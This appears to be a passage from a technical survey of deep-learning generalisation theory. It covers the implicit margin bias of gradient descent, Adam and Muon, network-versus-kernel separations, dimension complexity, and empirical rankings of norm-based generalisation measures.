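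The time needed to get within ε of the minimum is d²/ε⁴ times a polynomial in n, ln(1/ε) and the initial excess loss. This time is polynomial but can be very long. In the earlier two-layer example with λ = 10⁻⁶, the minimum loss was about 10⁻⁴. Getting within a factor of two of that minimum requires ε to be about 10⁻⁴, which makes 1/ε⁴ about 10¹⁶.

The infinite-width assumption is also hard to remove. In the theorem, noise replaces a fraction σ = exp(−d ln(1/ε) p) of the hidden units per unit of time, where p is another polynomial. For d = 20, ε = 0.01 and p = 1, σ is about 10⁻⁴⁰, so a finite network would need about 10⁴⁰ hidden units for the noise to replace even one per unit of time.

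Another condition excludes the ReLU. The theorem requires each unit's contribution to be differentiable and to grow by a factor of c² when its weights grow by a factor of c. For a unit of the form aφ(u·x), the second requirement forces φ to be a straight line on each side of zero, and the first forbids a kink at zero, so only linear activations satisfy both. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks meet every condition except differentiability, but they still apply the theorem to the XOR task. For ReLU networks, the result is better read as a strong heuristic. It explains why training very wide networks doesn't get stuck at poor solutions, but it doesn't prove that a network of practical size finds the minimum.

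### Gradient descent without a penalty

Many networks generalise well with little or no weight decay, as the CIFAR-10 experiment of Zhang and colleagues showed. Margin theory can explain this only if training has an implicit bias, a tendency to pick some solutions over others without any penalty in the objective. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss has the ideal bias when the classifier is linear and the data are separable. The weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution.

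*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends part of this result to deep networks, including ReLU networks without offsets. The training method is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The only assumption about training is that at some moment the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly.

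For the exponential loss E(θ) = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ)), the condition is E < 1. The proof replaces the smallest margin γ with ln(1/E), which is at most γ and at least γ − ln n. This gives a smoothed normalised margin

ν̃(θ) = ln(1/E) / ‖θ‖^L

which approaches the true one as the weights grow. The main step shows that ν̃ never decreases after the data are fitted.

Let g = −∇E be the velocity of the weights. Then E falls at the rate ‖g‖², and ln ν̃ changes at the rate

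‖g‖² / (E ln(1/E)) − L(θ·g)/‖θ‖²

To compare the two terms, we use homogeneity. Differentiating f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇f = L f. If qᵢ is the margin of training point i, then θ·g = L Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ) qᵢ. Every qᵢ is at least ln(1/E), so θ·g is at least L E ln(1/E). The rate of change of ln ν̃ is therefore at least

L [ ‖g‖²/(θ·g) − (θ·g)/‖θ‖² ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (θ·g)² is at most ‖θ‖²‖g‖², so the bracket is never negative. It is zero only if the velocity is parallel to the weights, so that the weights grow without changing direction.

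This also tells us where the direction ends up. Since no network can exceed the maximum normalised margin, ν̃ can't rise forever, and there must be moments at which the direction has almost stopped changing. At such a moment the weights are nearly parallel to g, which is a positive combination of the gradients of the margins. Points with larger margins have exponentially smaller weights in this combination. After rescaling so that the smallest margin is 1, the limit satisfies

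θ = Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

with every μᵢ ≥ 0, and μᵢ = 0 for each point with margin above 1. These are the KKT conditions for minimising ‖θ‖ subject to margins of at least 1. A KKT point is a point that satisfies them. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction of the weights does converge under gradient flow, so training ends at one such point.

The KKT conditions guarantee a global optimum for a linear classifier, whereas for a deep network they are necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, a function's derivative is zero at a minimum, but it can also be zero at a maximum or a saddle point.

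The theorem still implies that the smoothed margin is also non-decreasing, once the loss is small enough, if we divide by the product of the layers' norms instead of by ‖θ‖^L. The Frobenius-norm bound depends on this ratio, so up to the smoothing error it can only improve as training continues. However, the theorem sets no minimum for the margin when the network first fits the data, so a bound that starts out vacuous may remain so.

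The improvement is also slow. With two or more layers, ‖θ‖^L grows only in proportion to ln t, where t is the training time, so squaring t only doubles ‖θ‖^L. In an experiment on MNIST with a constant learning rate of 0.01, a convolutional network had a normalised margin of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than the loss at which ordinary training stops.

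For gradient descent with finite step sizes, the proof requires the network's output to be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

As a corollary, the limiting direction is the maximum-margin linear classifier on the features ∇f(x; θ), with the gradients taken at the limit. For ReLU networks, this holds for some choice of gradient at the kinks. The trained network is thus a maximum-margin kernel classifier, but its kernel is built from gradients at the end of training rather than at random initialisation, where the NTK takes them.

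### KKT points that are not optimal

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) examines how far a KKT point can be from the optimum. Its simplest ReLU example has two hidden units and two training points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose the first unit is initially active on both points and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither.

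The second unit then has zero gradient and never changes. The first unit's weights keep growing, and the direction of its incoming weights converges to (0, 1). Rescaled to margin 1, the limiting network has incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2 for the first unit and zeros for the second, so its squared weights sum to 8. A better network uses one unit for each point, with incoming weights in the direction of that point. Each unit is inactive on the other point, and the squared weights sum to about 3.9. Training therefore converges to less than half the maximum normalised margin.

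This KKT point isn't even a local optimum. Suppose we give the second unit tiny weights pointing towards the first training point, which adds 2s to the squared norm, and tilt the first unit slightly towards the second point. Both margins can then rise by about 0.5s, so we can shrink all the weights a little. This reduces the squared norm by about 4s, more than the 2s added. The original point still satisfies the KKT conditions because they only consider first-order changes. The second unit's weights have size √s, so a gain proportional to s is second-order.

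The gap can be arbitrarily large. If we replace 1/4 with a small height h, the squared weights sum to 2/h at the limit of training but to less than 4 at the optimum. For h = 0.01, the sum at the limit is 200, so the margin is more than 50 times smaller than the optimal one, and a margin bound requires more than 2,500 times as many examples.

Vardi and colleagues stress that this happens with constant probability under standard random initialisation, but that probability is small here. If the incoming weights start in uniformly random directions, the stated condition holds about 0.6% of the time. A single unit has an 84% chance of responding to exactly one of the two points, so wider networks are even less likely to start without such a unit. This agrees with the infinite-width results, where some units always point in every direction.

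Vardi and colleagues also worked out when a KKT point reached by gradient flow must be optimal:

| Network | What the KKT point is guaranteed to be |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network, any depth | a global optimum |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU network | nothing more than a KKT point |
| The same, if no hidden unit has all-zero incoming weights | nothing more than a KKT point |
| The same, if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training point | a local optimum, but perhaps not a global one |
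| Two-layer convolutional network, linear or ReLU | nothing more than a KKT point |

For networks of three or more layers with some connections missing, the limit may fail to be a local optimum even if every unit receives non-zero inputs. In linear networks of any depth, each layer still has the smallest possible norm given the other layers, so any improvement has to change at least two layers together. This weaker guarantee does not hold for ReLU networks in general.

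These are worst-case constructions, usually with one or two training points and chosen initial weights. They show that no theorem can guarantee the maximum margin for all ReLU networks, but they don't measure how far networks used in practice fall short of it. Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that training without a penalty does maximise a margin in infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth homogeneous activations. This margin is divided by a norm of the function the network computes. As with weight decay, the main gap between theory and practice is that real networks have finite width.

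### Steepest descent in other norms

Practitioners train most large networks with algorithms other than plain gradient descent, and the margin that training increases depends on the algorithm. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Flavors of Margin* for steepest descent, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent. At each step, these algorithms move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among all moves of a given size, and each way of measuring size gives a different algorithm.

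If the size of a weight update is the square root of the sum of squared changes, steepest descent is gradient descent. If it is the sum of absolute changes, steepest descent is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. If it is the largest absolute change, steepest descent is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the smallest margin divided by the L-th power of the algorithm's own norm increases, in its smoothed form, once the network fits the data. The limiting direction is a KKT point for minimising that norm subject to margins of at least 1. The proof has the same structure as the one above, with the general inequality between a norm and its dual in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. It assumes infinitely small steps but allows ReLU networks. (Tsilivis and colleagues name each margin after the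 dual norm, so their "ℓ₁ margin" is what most other papers call the ℓ∞ margin. Both terms mean the margin divided by a power of the largest absolute weight.)

| Algorithm | Weight size in the margin | Main assumptions beyond homogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | root of the sum of squares | infinitely small steps, or a smooth network |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | infinitely small steps |
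| Sign gradient descent | largest absolute weight | infinitely small steps |
| Muon | largest spectral norm of any layer | smooth network, fast-decaying learning rate, convergent direction |
| Adam, fast-decaying learning rate | largest absolute weight | the same, without the stability constant |
| Adam, constant learning rate, more than two layers | no fixed measure | no stability constant, loss tends to zero |

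In every case the limit is only a KKT point, so the counterexamples for gradient descent are a warning for the others too.

The change of norm matters for the generalisation bounds because the argument that made the XOR guarantee independent of width relies on the sum of squared weights. A network with p weights, the largest of which has absolute value 1, can have a sum of squares as large as p. If a two-layer network with a million weights has a largest absolute weight of 1 and a margin of 1, its margin may be only a millionth of the sum of squares. A bias towards a large margin relative to the largest weight therefore gives no width-independent guarantee on the margin relative to the sum of squares.

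Tsilivis and colleagues also tested whether the margins explain test accuracy. They labelled Gaussian inputs with a small, sparse network and trained wider networks on this data. Each algorithm reached a larger value of its own margin than the other algorithms, as the theory predicts, and smaller starting weights led to larger final margins. Coordinate descent reached good test accuracy in more runs, which makes sense for a sparse target, but those runs did not always have the largest margins.

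They then trained with gradient descent until the network fitted the data and switched to coordinate descent, so that only the late phase differed. The switch improved test accuracy only marginally, far less than using coordinate descent from the start did. They concluded that larger margins alone are unlikely to improve generalisation much in this setting, and that the early phase of training is important. This is a serious limitation of the approach, since all the theorems above describe only training after the data are fitted.

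### Muon and Adam

Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, takes a running average of each layer's gradient, keeps its singular directions and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that this is steepest descent with momentum, where step size is measured by the largest spectral norm of the change in any layer. Muon's limiting direction is a KKT point for minimising the largest spectral norm. As an earlier section showed, a limit on spectral norms alone cannot give a width-independent guarantee for ReLU networks, so this bias too is weaker than the one the XOR argument needs.

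Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, the first average is close to the gradient and the square root is close to its absolute value, so their ratio is close to 1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign gradient descent. The theorem is that, for smooth homogeneous networks, Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point for minimising the largest absolute weight. When people train the matrices with Muon and the remaining weights with Adam, as is common, the norm being minimised is the larger of the two optimisers' norms, with one scaled by the ratio of their learning rates.

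These results assume that the learning rate for a network with L layers falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. They also assume, without proving it, that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. The theorem extends to ReLU networks only if their gradients stabilise, and this condition appeared to fail in the paper's experiments with two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST. The margins in those experiments were still ordered as predicted, for both the ReLU and the squared ReLU. Normalised gradient descent had the largest margin relative to the sum of squared weights, Muon relative to the spectral norm, and Adam and sign descent with momentum relative to the largest weight.

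Most people use a constant or slowly falling learning rate. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that Adam behaves differently then. They considered learning rates proportional to t^α and found three regimes, whose boundaries depend on the number of layers:

| Layers L | Largest-weight margin if α is below | No fixed margin if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
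| 10 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Between the two boundaries, Adam still maximises the largest-weight margin in the KKT sense if the gradient direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it falls in the last column for networks with three or more layers.

The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients. Each step keeps a fraction β₂ of the old average, usually 0.999, so the average can't shrink faster than that. Once the data are fitted and the learning rate is high enough, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster. The average then consists almost entirely of old gradients, and its values for different weights shrink at the same rate, so their ratios settle at values that depend on the history of the run. From then on Adam acts like gradient descent with a separate fixed step size for each weight, and its limit is a KKT point for minimising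 a weighted sum of squares whose coefficients differ from run to run.

Gronich and Vardi proved that no fixed measure of size can replace this run-dependent one. They studied a linear network with one unit per layer and two-dimensional inputs. On suitable two-point datasets, they could steer the limiting direction to any point in a large region by changing only the starting weights. Any function that Adam implicitly minimises on all such datasets must therefore be constant. For wider deep linear networks, they ruled out every non-trivial convex measure, including all squared norms.

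The same mechanism determines how fast the loss falls. For all but the fastest-decaying learning rates, the loss eventually falls at a rate that depends on β₂ but, to leading order, not on the learning-rate schedule. With β₂ = 0.999, it falls by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps.

All these results on Adam leave out the stability constant, a small number such as 10⁻⁸ that practical versions add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradients become much smaller than this constant, it dominates the denominator and Adam turns into gradient descent. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that Adam then maximises the margin relative to the sum of squares. Tsilivis and colleagues observed both phases on two MNIST digits. With the default constant, the largest-weight margin rose first, and the sum-of-squares margin began to rise only after the loss had dropped below about 10⁻⁷.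 In theory, then, Adam's bias at the very end of training is the one the XOR argument needs, but networks rarely train for long enough to benefit from it.

### Spectral descent and the choice among equal margins

Even the exact maximum margin may not determine how well a classifier predicts. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, studied this for spectral descent, an idealised Muon without momentum, on a linear classifier whose inputs and weights are matrices. Since the model is linear, a KKT point is a global optimum here, but there can be several optima because the spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries 1 and t all have spectral norm 1 for any t between −1 and 1. When there are several optima, the margin problem alone doesn't determine which one training selects.

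In their task, each input is a signal matrix multiplied by the true label, plus a random rank-1 matrix unique to that example. Some training labels are wrong, and the classifier can fit those only by using the random matrices, which Braun and colleagues call shortcuts and which are useless on new data. They compared a collapsed arrangement, where all the shortcuts share a singular direction, with a dispersed one, where their directions are spread out at random.

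In a simulation with 100 examples and 45% wrong labels, both spectral descent and gradient descent fitted the training set after one step. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent predicted new data almost perfectly, while gradient descent was close to chance. When the shortcuts were dispersed and the data were otherwise unchanged, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

In the dispersed case, the outcome depends on whether the shortcuts are exactly or only nearly orthogonal. If they are exactly orthogonal, spectral descent adds the same amount of each shortcut at every step, and these amounts grow without limit. The signal grows only until the correctly and wrongly labelled examples have equal and opposite effects on it, so its proportion of the total goes to zero and predictions on new data end up at chance. Random shortcuts are only nearly orthogonal, and their tiny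 correlations are enough to preserve a small signal. Braun and colleagues proved that the test error then falls exponentially with n, even though the signal's proportion of the total shrinks as the matrices grow.

They also proved that a single step of spectral descent can fit the corrupted labels and generalise well under both arrangements. Continued training can increase the test error, even as the direction of the weights approaches a maximum-margin solution.

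## Separations proved by following the training itself

The network's guarantee on the d-against-d² task assumes that training ends at or near the weights of smallest norm. A proof can avoid this assumption by tracking gradient descent from random initial weights and bounding the error of the resulting network. Such proofs usually need a task designed to make the training steps easy to follow.

### A simple signal plus a small composite

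Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to explain a gap in practice. In 2019, a residual network classified 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 77% for an NTK and 85% for a kernel built from random features. Their targets have the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x))

Here F is a simple function of the input, G acts on the output of F, and α is a small number. Small two-layer networks with smooth activations can compute both F and G. Allen-Zhu and Li compare F to the part of CIFAR-10 that kernels can learn, and αG(F) to the part that only the residual network learns.

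The network has three layers and a skip connection. Its first hidden layer computes h(x) = A[Wx]₊, and its output is h(x) + A[V h(x)]₊, with offsets omitted from both formulas. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains W and V on one fresh example per step, while A keeps its random starting values. The first layer could therefore learn F and the second αG, but the labels contain only the sum, so SGD has to separate the two parts during training.

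Let C_F and C_G measure the size and smoothness of F and G. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a wide enough network reaches an expected squared error of ε, with probability at least 0.99, from

n = Õ(C_F²/ε²)

examples, for any ε above about (αC_G)⁴. This holds for every distribution of inputs, provided that x and F(x) have length 1. The complexity of the composite does not appear. If F consists of two linear functions of d Gaussian coordinates and G is a polynomial of degree 10, order d examples are enough. Earlier analyses treated G(F(x)) as a single function of x and needed order d¹⁰.

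The proof has three steps.

1. While the weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values, few ReLUs switch on or off, so each layer is nearly linear in its own weights.
2. Within that distance there are weight changes W* and V* that make the first layer compute roughly F, and the second roughly αG of whatever the first layer outputs.
3. As long as the loss is above a certain error term, an SGD step moves the weights closer to this reference point on average. The distance to cover is limited, so the average loss over n steps is at most the error term plus about ‖W*‖_F/√n.

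Norms enter in the third step of the proof. The distance ‖W*‖_F is of order C_F, which gives n = C_F²/ε². The second layer needs to move only about αC_G, which the theorem requires to be small, so n does not depend on C_G. The proof uses no margin or uniform convergence, because each SGD step uses a fresh example, whose loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. SGD does not have to find the reference weights or any other solution of small norm, as long as the reference weights exist near the initialisation.

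The error term sets a floor that more examples do not lower. The first layer can't represent the composite, and this disturbs its training, so it learns F only up to an error of order α. The second layer applies αG to these distorted values, which gives an error of about α × α = α², or α⁴ after squaring. With α = 0.1 and C_G ignored, the floor is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for a network that learns F but misses the composite.

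Both layers have to train together. If we trained the first layer alone and then froze it, the second would receive only the distorted values and might be unable to correct the error. In a follow-up paper, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that, given enough examples, joint training can also correct the first layer and so remove the error floor.

### Why every kernel needs d^k examples

To compare this with kernels, Allen-Zhu and Li take inputs whose coordinates are random signs divided by √d. The target has k outputs and depends on k unknown coordinates. Output j is the j-th chosen coordinate's sign plus α times the product of all k chosen signs, so F is linear and G is a polynomial of degree k. The network reaches an error of order α⁴, times a factor exponential in k, with Õ(k²d/α⁸) examples, which is Õ(d) for fixed k and α.

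There are C(d, k) possible targets, one for each choice of k of the d coordinates, and C(d, k) is of order d^k. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that with n ≤ C(d, k)/1000 examples, any kernel method has an error above α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets. This includes methods that use the Gaussian kernel or the NTK of any architecture, and the weights βᵢ can depend on the labels in any way. The theorem has to exclude some targets because one can always build a kernel for a single target, as in the XOR task.

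This follows from counting dimensions, as in the lower bound for RFM. The n functions K(xᵢ, ·) are fixed before the labels are known, so every function a kernel method can learn lies in a space of n dimensions. The C(d, k) products of k signs are uncorrelated, so an n-dimensional space captures on average at most a share n/C(d, k) of each product's squared size, which is 1/1000 here. It can therefore capture more than a tenth of the squared size for at most 1% of the products. Learning F first doesn't help, since adding all d single signs to the space adds only d dimensions.

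A kernel method's function space is fixed before the relevant coordinates are known from the labels, so it must cover every candidate composite. The network can identify the k relevant coordinates from F, which leaves only one candidate.

This argument uses no norms, and it also applies to linear regression on D fixed features. If D is at most C(d, k)/1000, the error stays above α²/16 for 99% of the targets even with unlimited data. Fitting D weights takes at least D steps, so the network also takes less computing time.

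The two guarantees separate the network from the kernel only at large d. For k = 4 and α = 0.1, the network's count k²d/α⁸ falls below the kernel's threshold once d exceeds about 34,000. This estimate ignores constants. The definition of C_F alone contains one, for which Allen-Zhu and Li suggest 10⁴, and the bound squares it, which moves the crossover past d = 15 million.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment shows a gap at a much smaller size. The inputs were 30 random signs, F consisted of the 15 products of neighbouring pairs, and G multiplied four of those, with α = 0.3. A method that learns F but misses the composite has an error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35. They trained on 500 or 1,000 examples and searched over widths, learning rates and weight decay. Only the three-layer residual network learned any of the composite. The kernels failed, but so did fully connected networks with two and three layers,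 so part of the advantage comes from the architecture. They have no theorem about that part.

When they made the simple part smaller than the composite, learning the composite became practically impossible. This fits their failure to train a network on a product of six signs, which has no simple part to start from.

### Deeper hierarchies and sharper counts

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) extends the idea of learning the simple part first to examples that carry many labels. Some labels are simple functions of the input, others are simple functions of those labels, and so on for any number of levels. SGD that trains a residual network one layer at a time learns all the labels to any accuracy from polynomially many examples, without being given the level of each label. Any circuit of polynomial size can appear as one of the labels. However, the training data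 must include the intermediate labels, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's network is trained only on the sum.

Other analyses get sharper bounds on the number of examples needed by fixing the input distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, study polynomials of a few unknown directions of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. A two-layer network trained layer by layer learns them from about d examples in about d² time, close to the least possible for any method. Early in training, each hidden unit's weights change roughly as if they were repeatedly multiplied by a matrix estimated from the data, which amplifies the matrix's strongest directions. The proof trains the first layer long enough to suppress noise but stops before all the units line up with the single strongest direction. It does not cover targets with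 directions that the network can detect only after learning others.

### Does the advantage survive every input distribution?

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked this in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, an open problem for the learning theory conference COLT. They measure fixed features by dimension complexity. For a class of ±1-valued functions, this is the smallest number p for which some p features ψ(x) let us write every function h in the class as

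h(x) = sign(w·ψ(x)) for all x

with its own weights w. The features may depend on the class but not on h. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have dimension complexity at most d. The XOR of two unknown coordinates has at most d(d − 1)/2, with one feature per pair. For parities, which are products of any subset of d signs, it is 2^Ω(d), meaning 2 to the power of at least a constant times d.

A class with a very large dimension complexity has a very small margin under every kernel, even one with infinitely many features. If a kernel classified every input correctly for every function in the class, with normalised margin γ, we could project its features at random onto about ln(number of inputs × number of functions)/γ² dimensions and keep every sign. The dimension complexity is therefore at most about that number, so it can be very large only if γ is very small.

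A network that learns a class under every input distribution may need training time of at least a constant times the class's dimension complexity. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states this formally as a conjecture that if a ReLU network with S weights learns the class in T steps of SGD, the dimension complexity is at most a constant times T × S. The conjecture covers only natural networks, because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that specially built networks can simulate general learning algorithms, including Gaussian elimination, which learns parities easily.

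Allen-Zhu and Li's targets don't settle this question. Since α is below 1, adding α times a product of signs to a sign never changes whether the output is positive or negative. The target is therefore linear as a classification task, with dimension complexity at most d, and the network has an advantage only in squared error.

Feldman and colleagues also asked this question about statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms query the average of a chosen function of input and label and receive an answer correct up to a tolerance, without access to individual examples. Theorists often use them as a stand-in for gradient training because a gradient is an average of this kind.

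Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026) answered this version. The input has q blocks of q² bits each, so d = q³. Each function in the class is a disjunction of q conjunctions, one per block, such as "(bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off in block 1) or (bit 2 is on in block 2)".

The dimension complexity of this class is 2^Ω(q). The signs of its functions form a table with one row for each function and one column for each input. If p features were enough, the values w·ψ(x), with one w for each function, would form a matrix of rank at most p with the same signs as the table. Razborov and Sherstov had proved that any matrix with the same signs as a certain part of this table has rank at least 2^Ω(q).

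Learning the class is easier. The label is positive whenever any of the conjunctions is true, so if the labels are nearly balanced, some conjunction is true on at least about 1/(3q) of the inputs. Predicting with that conjunction alone beats guessing by about 1/(5q). Patel finds such a conjunction with a recent algorithm and combines many of these weak predictors by boosting. This takes 2^Õ(q^(2/3)) queries.

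### One noisy step and a trained output layer

In October 2026, Daniel Barzilai showed that gradient training of a ReLU network learns the same class. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* uses a two-layer network of width m whose hidden units form q groups, each connected to one block of the input. Every unit receives its block's bits and their negations, 2q² values in all, of which exactly q² are on.

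Training has two stages. In the first, the hidden layer takes a single step of sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by 1 unless its gradient is zero. During this step only, random noise shifts each hidden unit's offset separately for each example. In the second stage, the hidden layer stays fixed and SGD trains the output weights within a ball of fixed radius.

The noise makes some units respond to only a few positive examples. For example, in a block of four bits with the conjunction "bit 1 on, bit 3 off", a unit with a positive output weight might respond only to 1100 and 1001. The step adds 1 to the weight of every bit value that occurs in at least one of these examples. Only "bit 1 off" and "bit 3 on" occur in neither, and these are the two ways to violate the conjunction. Every example contains the same number of bit values, so the unit's input is now a constant minus the number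 of violations, apart from small random terms.

In larger blocks, a few examples do not eliminate all the irrelevant values, so a unit also counts some that have nothing to do with the conjunction. The proof allows up to r of these and combines many units into a polynomial that equals 1 when there are no violations and is close to 0 when there are 1 to r. Units with the right noise are very rare, so the network must be wide enough to contain some. Isolating a suitable set of examples contributes about q²/r to the logarithm of the width, and the polynomial contributes about √r. Both terms equal q^(2/3) when r = q^(4/3).

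Training to error ε takes total time exp(O(q^(2/3) ln²(q/ε))) under every input distribution, while the dimension complexity is at least 2^Ω(q). For large enough q, the dimension complexity exceeds any power of the training time. With ε = 0.1 and all unknown constants set to 1, however, the lower bound on dimension complexity overtakes the training time only at several hundred million conjunctions, or more than 10²⁵ input bits.

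The first-stage analysis counts units, and only the second stage uses a norm-based bound on the error. In the second stage, some output weights of length at most √2 classify most inputs with a margin of about 1, and the standard bound for SGD on a convex loss with n examples then has the form rB/√n. Here r bounds the length of the output weights, and B is the length of the vector of hidden outputs. Since B grows like √m, the number of examples needed grows with the width m.

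Barzilai presents this as a negative answer to the question posed by Feldman and colleagues. That conclusion depends on accepting the algorithm as natural, even though the network's connections match the blocks of the task and the first step uses gradient signs and added noise. It is still an open question whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a comparable separation.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

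Both results claim to be distribution-free, but they compare different things:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Barzilai |
|---|---|---|
| Task | regression, squared error | classification, share of errors |
| Error the network reaches | about α⁴ | any ε below 1/4 |
| Inputs covered by the network's guarantee | every distribution | every distribution |
| What the lower bound counts | examples for a kernel, or number of features | number of features |
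| When fixed features fail | on random signs, for 99% of targets | when they must fit every function on every input |

A lower bound on a kernel's error can't hold for every distribution, because a kernel learns the task as easily as a network does if only a few coordinates are ever non-zero. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore prove their lower bound for random signs, where kernels have a definite error.

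Dimension complexity requires an exact fit on every input, so it doesn't depend on a choice of distribution. A class can have high dimension complexity even when a modest number of features gets nearly all inputs right for nearly all its functions. Karchmer and Malach (2025) proved in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* that if SGD with gradients of limited precision learns a class under every distribution, a polynomial number of random features approximates most functions in the class. This number is polynomial in the number of steps, the number of weights and the inverse of the precision.

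Their proof uses statistical queries, so it also applies to Patel's class. For any probability distribution over the functions in that class, about 2^Õ(q^(2/3)) random features approximate 99% of them to any fixed error, and Barzilai's training time has the same form. The proven advantage on this class is therefore limited to exact fits and the functions outside that 99%. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound is consistent with this, because a linear function already gets the signs of their targets right. The limit on gradient precision is necessary, because SGD with sufficiently precise gradients can learn parities, and no polynomial number of random features can approximate most parities.

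## Whether the bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation

Critics object that norm-based bounds are too large to guarantee anything about real networks, and that they rank networks in the wrong order. They also argue that uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all of these bounds, may be unable to explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalise, whichever norm is used. These objections need separate answers, because a bound or other measure can rank networks correctly without giving a useful guarantee.

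The complaint that these bounds are too large is mostly right. A standard ResNet-18 has a path norm of about 10³⁰, and although Lei and Xie's bound stayed below 1, it covers only networks with one hidden layer and easy two-class tasks. Theorists usually reply that they don't try to optimise the constants in their proofs, and that a bound is meant to show which properties of a network matter. Experiments can test the second claim, because if the norms in a bound matter, networks with a larger bound should tend to have a larger generalisation gap.

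### Rankings by norm and margin, 2018 to 2020

Doubts about margins are older than deep learning. In 1999 Leo Breiman designed a boosting algorithm that produced uniformly larger margins than the standard method but had a higher test error. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman’s Dilemma in Neural Networks*, found something similar in convolutional networks. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted, and divided the margins by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant based on the product of the spectral norms.

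With 50 channels and 92,610 weights, the network began to overfit after about ten epochs. At about the same time, the larger normalised margins stopped growing and began to shrink, so one could have used the training data alone to choose when to stop. With 400 channels and about 5.8 million weights, the test error rose in much the same way, but all the normalised margins kept improving. This doesn't contradict the margin bound, because limiting only the spectral norms doesn't give a guarantee that is independent of width.

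Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison of generalisation measures. They took seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), gave each three values, and trained all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset of house-number photographs brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, because differences in training loss could otherwise have predicted the generalisation gap.

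*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* scored more than 40 measures with Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over the pairs. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

A measure can get a decent τ by tracking one influential hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, averaged it over the groups, and then averaged over the seven hyperparameters to get Ψ. A measure that captured only depth and otherwise ranked networks at random would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

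| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Frobenius distance from the start | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| Inverse of the raw margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
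| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The spectral bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. Much of this error comes from depth. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but the product of spectral norms tends to grow with every layer, so the bound ranked networks of different depths as badly as counting weights did. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually shrank the gap but went with larger norms. Distance from the initial weights ranked the networks worse than distance from zero, even among networks trained without weight decay, which counts against the idea that subtracting the random initial weights should improve a bound.

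Among the norms, only the path norm correlated positively with the generalisation gap for all seven hyperparameters. The best measures overall describe sharpness, which is how easily a small change to the weights raises the training error. Jiang and colleagues warn that none of these correlations establishes a cause, because a hyperparameter may affect the measure and the gap separately.

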